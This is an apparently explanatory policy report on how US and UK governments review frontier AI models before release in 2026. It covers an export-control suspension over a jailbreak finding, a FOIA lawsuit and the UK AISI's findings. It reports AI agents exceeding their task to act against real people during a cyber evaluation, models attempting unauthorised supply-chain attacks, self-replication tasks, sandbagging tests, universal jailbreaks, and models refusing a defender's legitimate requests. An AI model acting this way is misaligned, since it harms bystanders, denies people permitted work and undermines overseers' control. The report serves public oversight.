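Ten days after Trump signed the order, and well before the framework existed, the Commerce Department forced a company to withdraw two models. Five Democratic senators described this in a letter published by the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner (*Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

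On June 12 the department used a rarely used export control power to direct Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Within hours, the company had switched off both models for everyone.

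Commerce and Anthropic then negotiated in private for eighteen days. On June 26 the department let a defined group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the remaining controls. Forlini reports that the government worked with the company to strengthen the models' security before restoring access.

The department did not disclose its national security concern at the time. The senators wrote that officials later described it as a narrow "jailbreak" finding, meaning a way around the models' safeguards. The Congressional Research Service mentions a model "showing advanced cyber capabilities". The two descriptions are compatible, since a jailbreak matters more in a model that is good at hacking, but they would lead to different rules. Researchers regularly find jailbreaks in released models, so a policy of suspending a model for any jailbreak would affect nearly every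 developer.

Without published criteria, customers couldn't tell what would bring Anthropic's models back, or whether the same thing might happen to a competitor's product. On June 26 OpenAI limited public access to its new model, GPT-5.6, after talks with the administration, then released it more widely on July 9. Nobody outside the negotiations can judge whether the government held the two companies to the same standard.

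The department may have had a good reason to act quickly, and the senators accepted that its security concerns could have been real. An emergency leaves no time to write rules, but a government can decide in advance what counts as an emergency, who may declare one and how a company can get a restriction lifted. It can publish those rules without revealing a specific weakness.

The episode also changes what "voluntary" means under the framework, because a company that declines a review knows the government can use another power after release. A source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". That may well lead companies to take part, and it gives them a reason to want the government's terms in writing.

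### Requests from senators and advocacy groups

The senators' letter was dated August 3, the day the White House confirmed that the framework was complete. Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly addressed it to six officials, including Commerce Secretary Lutnick and National Cyber Director Cairncross. They asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

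They made nine requests. They asked for the public process and standards for deciding whether a model is dangerous enough to restrict, and the criteria for imposing, narrowing or lifting restrictions. In particular, they asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak or a fixable flaw from a capability that creates unacceptable risk. They also asked which agencies and officials make these decisions, and whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking.

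The senators asked what legal authority the administration would use for restrictions, and how it keeps records when it tells a company, even informally, to change a model. Those records are important for transparency because an official who asks for a change by phone may leave nothing for Congress or the public to find later. The senators also wanted companies to have notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, timelines and a way to appeal.

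The other requests were about disruption to customers and competition with China. The senators argued that businesses would turn to Chinese models if American ones could disappear without warning. They cited the share price of one Chinese AI company, which roughly doubled after the Anthropic suspension. The timing fits, but share prices move for many reasons. They also pointed out that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the break-in because American models refused too many of its requests. This shows that cautious safeguards can hinder defenders, but it's weaker evidence about secret government procedures, since the letter doesn't show that those procedures caused the refusals.

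The senators did not ask for the text of the framework, and news that the White House would withhold it broke only the next day. A coalition of 28 organisations asked for the text on September 9 in a letter to Trump. The AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published the letter and led the effort with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories ranged from the conservative group Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, and included Thierer's R Street Institute.

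The coalition accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of the framework, but it wanted the "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details". It argued that Congress needs the full text while drafting its own rules, and that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench them and let them shape the rules in their favour.

The coalition also warned in its letter that the government would gain the power to "deny or restrict access for the general public". Section 3 grants no such power, but after the Anthropic suspension the coalition had reason to worry that officials might use what they learn in a voluntary review to justify restrictions under another law.

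*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that pressure had been growing for weeks by then. OpenAI had just released Astra, its first model to reach the company's highest cybersecurity risk level, and a nonprofit had sued to obtain the framework. On the day of the coalition's letter, a White House official told Axios only that the administration was continuing to work with industry on implementation. CBS News reported a day later that the framework was still unpublished.

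### The September accord

On September 29, Trump announced a different agreement with AI companies, and this time he posted the text on social media. He signed it at the White House with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives the agreement's title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

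The companies promised to set up strong internal controls, including monitoring of their models' capabilities and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). Each would hire an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and would create a board committee to review the auditor's reports. According to the text, it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised it before.

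The accord is public, but it isn't a government assessment plan. The companies and their auditors do the checking, and the reports go to the companies' own boards. Neither account of the accord mentions a capability threshold, a testing schedule or a requirement to publish what the auditors find.

Officials offered few details about monitoring. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". He planned to name someone to oversee it after consulting the industry. Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce the commitments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the same event that the mechanism for addressing AI's risks was "still under discussion".

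Trump also told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are complex. This is an odd position, since officials are supposed to examine models within 30 days under his administration's own framework. If outside review is that difficult, the government has more reason to let independent experts comment on its methods.

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord a start. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including on safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing", given the recent hacking incidents. The dispute is hard to settle from the text, because the accord's value depends on how independent the auditors are and what happens when they find a problem.

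A few days later, Trump named the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead the new Super Intelligence Force with three other officials. The Force is to consult consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its job includes putting the accord into practice, and Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards, Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. The Force has no statutory authority, Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, so it can't compel a company to hand over an audit unless another agency uses its own powers.

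The White House still did not release the testing framework. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, in The Information, reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to hand over key documents about the framework despite a September agreement with the nonprofit that had sued.

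## The lawsuit to obtain the US framework

Anyone can ask a federal agency for a document under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and can sue if the agency refuses. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarian government in the United States, requested the framework on August 7, 2026, four days after the White House confirmed that it was complete. The group sued on September 1. On October 30 the government replied that it had found 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none. It gave national security as one reason, although a White House official had implied in August that the framework was unclassified.

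### From the request to the refusal

An agency has 20 business days to answer a FOIA request and 10 calendar days to decide whether to speed it up. A requester who is refused normally appeals within the agency first, but can go straight to a federal court if the agency misses its deadline. The judge makes a fresh decision on whether the law allows the agency to withhold the records. The agency has to justify its refusal, and the requester doesn't have to show any need for the documents.

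FOIA applies to agencies but not to the president's closest advisers. Protect Democracy sent its request to four bodies covered by the law: the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House science office, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department bureau that had given Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with its June directive. In its *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026), the group asked for the complete text of the framework, the names of the participating companies, and the legal authority the government was using. It requested the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the White House launched in July to coordinate the repair of software flaws. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

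ONCD answered on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". Its statistics give that some support. Between April and June, it received 13 requests and processed 110, but still had a backlog of 144, which would take about four months to clear at that pace (Office of the National Cyber Director, 2026). The Treasury and the Commerce bureau missed the ten-day deadline, and the science office asked the group to resend its request by another route.

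Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argued that information about the framework could become outdated within weeks, because each new model gave officials another occasion to apply rules that outsiders could not check. It contrasted the government's silence with the response to the Hugging Face break-in. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report, and two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had published their own analysis. Researchers working on the same failure, however, could not find out whether the government tested for it.

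The group also asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that takes effect before the case is decided, to make the agencies produce the records by September 30. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) concedes that such orders are uncommon in FOIA cases, but cites six in which judges set a deadline so that records would arrive in time for a public debate, including one from 2006 about the legal justification for warrantless wiretapping. Such an order controls only how fast an agency answers, so the agency can meet the deadline and still withhold all the records.

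The science office answered quickly, releasing 132 pages by mid-September. The AI researcher and commentator Marcus (2026) described them as almost entirely redacted in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The pages showed little except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

On September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the text of the framework, the GOLD EAGLE terms that officials had given AI companies, documents identifying trusted partners, and records showing the government's legal authority. The two sides also reached the September agreement that The Information reported.

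### The thirty withheld records

A requester can hardly argue about a document that only the other side has read. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), a law professor faced this problem when seeking government reports on how agencies managed their staff, and the appeals court told the government to itemise what it was withholding and why. Lawyers now call such a list a Vaughn index. It lets the requester challenge each claim and helps the judge spot weak ones.

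ONCD sent its index and a covering letter on behalf of all four defendants. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a post on a small blog about AI disputes, describes the contents of both documents.

| Withheld records | Pages | Date in 2026 | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | 1, 3 and 5 |
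| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The public learned some new facts even from this short list. The framework is seven pages long, so it probably contains little technical detail about testing. Officials began sending the messages about trusted partners on June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework, so they were choosing partners before they had finished the rules. They also said the partners' names came from confidential customer lists that ONCD had received for national security purposes. If companies mostly nominate their own customers, a hospital or water utility that buys from none of those companies may have no way to become a trusted partner.

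The index lists nothing described as terms for GOLD EAGLE. The government may never have written any down for companies, or it may have searched in the wrong place. Protect Democracy can ask the judge to examine how thorough the search was.

ONCD also claimed that it could not release any part of the records. FOIA requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from the exempt material, so this claim has to hold for every passage in the 60 pages. A judge who doubts it can read the pages in private, which would not take long.

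### Exemption 1 and the claim of "grave damage"

Exemption 1 protects information that officials have properly classified under an executive order. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, allows information to be classified only if an authorised official finds that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security and can describe that damage. The information must also belong to a listed category, such as intelligence methods or the vulnerabilities of systems related to national security.

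The rules set three classification levels by the harm expected from disclosure: "damage" to national security for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. ONCD wrote that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security", which does not match the wording for any level.

ONCD probably meant Top Secret, since only that level is defined in terms of grave damage. If so, the August meeting is hard to explain. Only people with a security clearance, a signed secrecy agreement and a need to know may see classified information, yet officials reportedly let company staff read the framework as long as they didn't copy it. Unless everyone in the room held a clearance, that precaution was far weaker than Top Secret material requires.

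The wrong phrase in a letter won't decide the case, because ONCD can correct it in a sworn statement. The official's remark in August is more awkward, because either part of the text was already classified and the official spoke imprecisely, or someone classified it later. The rules allow officials to classify a document after a FOIA request arrives, but only if a senior official directs the decision for each document. Protect Democracy can ask who made the decision and when.

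The government's best argument is that judges usually defer to national security officials on this question and give substantial weight to their sworn explanation if it is plausible. An earlier disclosure defeats the exemption only if it was official and public and revealed the same specific information, so an anonymous comment to a reporter would not qualify. The framework also reportedly covers how officials will store unreleased models and who may use them, which would interest a foreign intelligence service that wanted to steal one.

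That is a good reason to black out the passages on storage, but not to hide how a company asks for a review, how long the review takes or whether the company can appeal. The classification rules require officials to mark which portions of a document are classified, so a judge could ask for the marked copy and see how much of the seven pages they considered secret.

For the messages to AI companies, the government can argue that a complete list is more sensitive than any single name. Officials may classify a compilation of harmless facts if together they reveal something more, and a list of every bank and power company with early access would also show attackers which ones lack it. But officials may send classified information only over approved secure systems. If they used ordinary email, the government will struggle to claim that the messages were classified at the time.

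### Exemption 3 and the 2015 cybersecurity law

Under Exemption 3, an agency can withhold information that another statute requires it to keep from the public. ONCD relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to share what they know about attacks. The act bars agencies from releasing the "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" they receive from companies. A threat indicator might be the method an attacker used to get past a password check, and a defensive measure might be a procedure for blocking that attack.

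The framework does not fit this description well, because the act protects information that companies give to the government, and officials wrote the framework before showing it to companies. ONCD could argue that some of the companies' comments on the draft described ways to protect a model from theft. It would have to identify those passages, and it would still need another exemption to withhold the rest of the text.

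The government has a better case for withholding the lists of partners, because those lists did come from companies. It could argue that companies submit the names so that the partners can find and fix flaws in their systems, which makes the lists part of a defensive measure. That stretches the definition a long way, since a customer's name does not describe an attack or a defence. If the judge accepted the argument, an agency could withhold almost anything a company told it in connection with security.

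The act's protections were due to expire on September 30, 2026, unless Congress extended them. Expiry would not have helped Protect Democracy much, because the act still protects information that companies shared before that date, and every message in the index is dated earlier.

### Exemption 4 and the trusted partners

Exemption 4 protects confidential commercial information from outside the government. The Supreme Court set the current test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case in which a South Dakota newspaper sought sales data on shops that accepted food stamps. The court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The government no longer has to prove that release would cause the owner substantial competitive harm.

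This may be the government's strongest claim about the partners' names. Companies often keep their customer lists confidential because a rival could use them to take business. Executive Order 14409 also calls for confidentiality rules in the framework.

Protect Democracy can reply that a list of approved partners is different from a customer list. Suppose a company submitted 200 customers and officials cleared 40 of them. Clearing those 40 was a government decision, so the public has a stronger claim to know about it than about the list the company submitted. But publishing the 40 names would also reveal 40 of the company's customers.

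The judge could order the government to release the messages with the names blacked out. Readers might then learn how many partners officials approved and what reasons they gave. But without knowing who got access, they couldn't check for favouritism, one of the group's main worries. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, accuses the administration of using its regulatory power to make companies compete for favourable treatment.

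### Exemption 5 and the working law doctrine

Exemption 5 covers memos and letters within or between agencies that the government would not have to hand over to an opponent in an ordinary lawsuit. ONCD invoked three privileges under it, covering deliberations, presidential communications and legal advice.

The deliberative process privilege lets agencies withhold opinions and drafts written before a decision, so that officials can disagree frankly. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which campaigns for access to government records, reports that requesters call it the "withhold it because you want to" exemption. An agency may release a document even if the privilege covers it. Since 2016, FOIA has barred agencies from using the privilege unless they reasonably foresee that disclosure would cause harm.

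ONCD can easily justify withholding the draft executive order, because the deliberative and legal-advice privileges are meant to protect documents like it. The draft is dated three days after Trump refused to sign an earlier version and nine days before he signed the final one. It contains discussion between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that gives the executive branch legal advice.

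It is more surprising that the government offered this draft as its record of the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. Officials finished the framework two months later, and the index contains no later document that explains its legal basis. They may think a voluntary scheme doesn't need one, since no statute stops a company from showing its model to the government, but they could easily say so in public.

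The framework itself is much harder to describe as deliberation. Once an agency adopts a policy and begins to apply it, the policy becomes part of its "working law", which the deliberative process privilege does not protect. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), a case about memos from lawyers at the federal labour relations board. The board had to disclose memos in which the lawyers told staff to drop a complaint, because that ended the matter, but it could withhold memos in which they told staff to go ahead, because those cases still had to be argued and decided. Five years later, a federal appeals court in Washington applied similar reasoning to the Energy Department, which had been using unpublished legal memos to guide its auditors, and warned agencies against developing a body of "secret law".

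By this standard, the framework looks finished, since officials presented it to companies as the terms of a programme they could join. The government could respond that a voluntary framework binds nobody and so isn't law, and that the definition of a covered model was reportedly still unsettled in September. The Supreme Court gave some support to this kind of argument in *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), when it allowed agencies to withhold draft opinions that they had never adopted as their final position, even though no later version replaced them. But if the government argued that the framework was unfinished, it would have to explain why officials told the public it was done.

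Showing the text to companies also creates a problem for ONCD's claim, because Exemption 5 covers only communications inside the government. In 2001 the Supreme Court refused to extend it to letters between the Interior Department and Native American tribes that were pursuing their own interests in a dispute over water. AI companies also have their own interests in how the government reviews their models. ONCD claimed Exemption 5 for the framework it had shown the companies, but not for its messages to them. Its best reply is that nobody was allowed to take a copy, so the document stayed in the government's possession. That distinction seems weak, since the companies learned what the document contained.

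The presidential communications privilege is more useful to the government because it can protect a final decision as well as the advice before it. It covers communications with the president and close White House advisers about presidential decisions. In 2013, a federal judge in Washington limited the privilege by ordering the Obama administration to release an unclassified directive on foreign aid that it had distributed widely within the government. The judge criticised the idea of governing through secret law. The framework has circulated more widely than that directive, since people outside the government have read it. However, other judges of the same court do not have to follow the ruling.

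A finished policy shown to companies therefore probably can't count as deliberation. But Protect Democracy could win this argument and still not get the framework, because the working law doctrine counters only Exemption 5. If the judge accepts that officials properly classified all seven pages, those pages stay secret even if the policy is final, so the case is likely to depend on Exemption 1.

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims by November 6. Next, the government would usually defend its index with sworn statements and ask for judgment without a trial. Either side can appeal, so a final decision could come after several more generations of AI models.

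### The precedent of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government has previously released secret rules about dangerous technical information. When its agencies discover flaws in widely used software, as they sometimes do, they can tell the manufacturer, which makes everyone safer, or keep quiet and use the flaw for spying. Officials weigh these choices through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where "equities" means the agencies' competing interests.

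In 2014 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, requested the rules under FOIA and then sued the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The government released a redacted copy of its 2010 policy in September 2015 and a fuller version in January 2016. The fuller version describes how an agency reports a flaw and how a board of officials decides what to do with it, though some passages remained blacked out.

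The White House went further in November 2017 and published an unclassified charter. The charter named the agencies on the review board, which range from the CIA to the Commerce Department, and listed the factors they weigh, such as how many people use the software and how likely someone else is to find the flaw. It also set deadlines, a voting procedure and a way to contest a decision. The flaws themselves and a classified annex stayed secret. Congress later required yearly reports, one of which revealed that the government had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023.

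The lawsuit was only part of the reason officials published the charter. They did so voluntarily, nearly two years after the last release in the FOIA case. Earlier in 2017, criminals and foreign hackers had used a stolen NSA tool in attacks that shut down hospitals and shipping companies around the world, and members of Congress had proposed writing the process into law.

Protect Democracy is asking for a similar division, with the procedure public and the technical material private. The charter weakens any general claim that describing a process must endanger the secrets it handles. But a manufacturer can't use the charter to influence whether the NSA finds a flaw in its product, while an AI developer that knew the exact threshold for a covered model could train or present its model to score just below it. The comparison therefore supports publishing the steps of a review more than publishing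 the exact threshold.

Agencies can run the vulnerabilities process without any manufacturer's consent, and they mostly handle information they found themselves. The AI framework, by contrast, depends on companies handing over unreleased products and customer lists, so the government has to protect commercial secrets that rarely arise in the older process. The government also needs companies to volunteer, which gives it a stronger reason to publish the framework's terms.

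The least encouraging part of the older case is how long it took. The charter appeared three and a half years after the Electronic Frontier Foundation's request. The rules for handling software flaws were still useful by then, but a framework for reviewing the AI models of 2026 may be obsolete by 2030.

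## The UK institute that publishes its priorities and findings

On September 28, 2026, while Protect Democracy was still waiting for the US framework, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. The finding appears in *Updates on AISI's work*, a list of posts that goes back to February 2024. AISI has announced its priorities for almost as long as it has existed, but it has told the public much less about what happens after a bad result. It also has no legal power to demand access to a model.

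### From a discussion paper to a research agenda

Just before it founded AISI, the UK government explained why it wanted to study frontier AI. *Frontier AI*, its discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, covers two of the eight parts of an assessment plan: the risks and, through its definition of frontier AI, the models. Officials stated that the paper was not government policy, that it left out many risks, and that some experts thought other risks, which it did include, were overstated. They also warned that better prompts or tools can cheaply make a finished model more capable. At the same time, the government encouraged AI companies to publish their own safety policies.

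AISI first described its approach to evaluations in February 2024, adding its criteria for choosing models and an outline of its methods. The trade association techUK (2024) thought companies could learn from the announcement which risks AISI was prioritising and consider them while developing their products.

AISI soon became more open about its methods. In April 2024 it released Inspect, its testing software, for anyone to use. A month later, according to its *Fourth progress report*, it published its first headline results, from tests of publicly available models. In October it explained that it focused on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing models in general ability, and in November it released dozens of evaluations. AISI also argued that state testers can draw on national security information in designing evaluations.

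The AI Security Institute's research agenda of May 2025 covers risks, methods and, in part, who does the work. The institute named partners including the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. It called the agenda a "snapshot in time", so readers know that the priorities will change, but a plan with a date for its next revision would be a stronger commitment.

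### The Frontier AI Trends Report

For its first two years, the AI Security Institute (AISI) shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In December 2025 it published an overview of that work, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on tests of more than 30 systems.

In the UK government's factsheet *AI Security Institute* (2025), officials said they were publishing to improve public understanding, build trust and counter both hype and misinformation. They also wanted to promote AISI's technical work, which is a reason to look closely at how AISI chose and presented its results. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, called the findings the "most robust public evidence from a government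 body so far".

The main results compare the best models at different dates. Unless AISI noted otherwise, it ran each task ten times per model.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks suited to someone with under a year's experience | Under 9% completed, late 2023 | 50% completed, 2025 |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% completed, late 2023 | Over 40% completed, mid-2025 |
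| More than 280 open-ended biology questions | 40% below the score of PhD-level experts, 2022 | 60% above it, 2025 |
| 11 simplified tasks related to a model copying itself to other computers | Under 5% success, early 2023 | Over 60% success, summer 2025 |
| Expert time needed to defeat a model's safeguards on biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, on a model released six months later |

The biology result is less dramatic than it sounds. The experts scored only 38% on these deliberately difficult questions, so a model whose score was 60% higher than theirs got about 61%.

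AISI also measured whether models help people without scientific training by asking them to write instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if one in five people with only the internet had succeeded, slightly more than half of those with a model would have. Writing feasible instructions is only one step towards carrying them out. In its wider testing, AISI scored such instructions on a ten-point scale and then tried a selection in a real laboratory.

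AISI has weaker evidence on that later step. In internal studies, novices with access to a model succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But more persistent novices may have both used the model more and been more likely to succeed anyway.

In its safeguard tests, AISI found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on many kinds of harmful request, for every system it examined. The rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours comes from only two systems in one of the best-defended areas. Basic, widely available attacks still worked on other recent systems. In data from a public competition, a model's general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in its resistance to attack, so buyers can't assume that a more capable model is safer.

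Several of the capability results are probably too low. AISI spent two weeks improving one leading model's scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps, and the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. AISI also looked for sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly in a test. Models could do this when told to, but AISI found no evidence of a model doing so spontaneously. This lack of evidence is only moderately reassuring, because AISI's detection methods were less accurate on a larger model and a more complex task.

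The report went out of date quickly. AISI had estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026, it had found that the length was doubling every few months, and two models had completed one of its simulated multi-step attacks.

The report describes the risks AISI plans to assess, the general class of models and, in most detail, the methods. It doesn't set a level of capability at which the government would act. AISI mentions that it compares models with the companies' own risk thresholds, which leaves the companies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

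### What AISI keeps private

AISI withheld the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, but it published how often it repeated a test and what the human experts scored.

AISI also pooled its results, saying it wanted to show trends rather than compare models or developers. As a result, a hospital choosing an AI system can't find out which ones were vulnerable to basic attacks. Naming the weakest system might help attackers, but that concern doesn't apply to a biology score, which reveals no particular flaw.

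AISI has named models more often since the end of 2025. By then it had tested more than 30 systems, but the titles and summaries in its list of posts named only five models it had evaluated. In 2026 it published separate cyber evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as well as the Kimi K3 assessment with CAISI.

The public knows less about AISI's agreements with developers. AISI announced a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and, in May 2026, a collaboration with Microsoft on high-risk capabilities, safeguards and societal resilience. Its summaries describe the subjects of the work but not the terms. To judge AISI's independence, a reader would need to know how early a company must provide a model, whether the company can ask for changes to a draft report, and who decides whether to publish if the two sides disagree.

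The response to a worrying result is also mostly private. AISI passes its findings to the developer, and the UK government says they help companies "make risk-aware deployment decisions", but the factsheet gives no example of a company that delayed or restricted a model as a result. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI found dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release. The public can't tell from that count whether developers fixed the serious ones before release.

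Anyone can request these records under the UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000, because AISI is part of a government department. Officials can refuse in order to protect national security or commercial interests, but in both cases they must weigh the public interest in disclosure. They don't have to do this for information that comes from or relates to the intelligence agencies, which has an absolute exemption. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, so records of the NCSC's cyber work with AISI would probably be the hardest to obtain.

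### An accident in AISI's own tests

AISI was more open when one of its own tests went wrong. In August 2026 it disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had taken sustained action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. The testers had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents used it to go beyond their task.

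AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and publicly listed three things it would do before restarting them: tighten its controls on internet access, monitor tests as they ran, and reconsider how it designed them. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026), published on October 1, reports that AISI had made these changes and could resume most of its testing. AISI could be just as open about models that fail its tests, by announcing in advance which results would lead it to recommend a delay.

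Later that month the AI Security Institute (AISI) published guidance for developers, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). AISI warned that AI progress had outpaced several practices companies use to manage risk, and that dangers now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. The guidance covers the practices developers most urgently need, so it reveals more about AISI's view of the risks than about its testing plans. AISI stressed that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements", but it hopes the practices can later inform formal technical standards.

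### Access without legal power

The AI Security Institute (AISI) can't compel a company to hand over a model, and would need new legislation to do so. It offers companies expertise instead. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and says its close work with companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches".

That access broke down in September 2026, when the White House asked leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The White House wanted to make sure the models were secure before developers shared them with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Anthropic declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026).

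The Trump administration reversed its request in October, and AISI regained access after 17 days. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) described the reversal as a softer approach to international work on AI safety. Seventeen days is more than half of the 30-day review period in Executive Order 14409. If a developer had released a model in that time, AISI could have tested it only after its release.

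### Whether dependence limits what AISI publishes

A tester that needs a company's goodwill has a reason to avoid embarrassing it. AISI's record is consistent with this concern. In the Trends Report, AISI said that some systems had poor safeguards but did not identify those systems, and it named few models before 2026.

The events of autumn 2026 are evidence that AISI does not avoid upsetting developers. It published the GPT-6 Astra finding four days after the press reported the White House request, when it most needed OpenAI's cooperation. On October 23, less than two weeks after it regained access, it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack in the incident AISI had disclosed in August. It would probably have left out the names if it were trying not to upset the companies.

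This evidence is limited, though, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, so OpenAI could not have stopped AISI from testing it. A bad result on an unreleased model is a harder case, because the company controls access and could fix the problem or cancel the release before anyone else hears of it. Outsiders can't tell how many such results AISI has not published.

AISI says it withholds some material to prevent manipulation and misuse, and to show general trends rather than rank companies. The government also argues that AISI's close relationship with developers makes the public safer, because AISI's findings improve safeguards in real products. These reasons don't show whether a developer can influence what AISI publishes. AISI could settle that by publishing the relevant terms of its agreements.

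Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI should rely less on early access. They suggest that it help British companies become trusted testers, and that it study neglected problems such as how to identify and trace AI agents. Neither task requires an unreleased model, so AISI could publish more of the work without worrying about a developer's reaction. However, it could end up running fewer tests before models are released.

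### Parliament and the missing law

Ministers have considered giving AISI a firmer legal basis. The campaign group ControlAI says the government promised to make AISI a statutory body when it responded to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of proposals for expanding the British AI industry. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* described a bill the government was then drafting on the public safety risks of frontier AI.

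The UK still had no frontier AI law in November 2026, when the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*. The committee called AISI's work "invaluable" but concluded that voluntary cooperation could not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagreed about safety.

The committee identified ten gaps in the UK's approach. The first two were that the UK has not defined acceptable harm or risk thresholds and has no legal power to obtain models. It also lacks independent checks on companies' safety claims, mandatory incident reports and a power to halt a release. Closing these gaps would supply much of what is missing from AISI's published plans, especially the consequences of a bad result. None of the ten concerns the publication of AISI's agreements or its unpublished results. However,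 the committee wants ministers to decide which risks society should accept and to answer to Parliament for those decisions, which they could hardly do if the thresholds were secret.

Departments normally reply to a committee's report within two months, so a response was not due until January 2027. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had already promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). That leaves open whether ministers consider a law on testing necessary. On November 30 the Prime Minister's office published a four-page letter that AISI had sent to Andy Burnham the day before, so at least some of AISI's correspondence with ministers reaches the public quickly.

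A legal power of access would have limits because, as the committee noted, most of the companies that build the most advanced models are based in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction. Parliament could require a test before a company sells a model in Britain, but if the White House told an American developer not to hand over its model, the developer might delay its British release. A law requiring AISI to publish its thresholds and a testing schedule would be easier to enforce, because it would apply to a British public body.

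## The European Union's published powers and confidential evaluations

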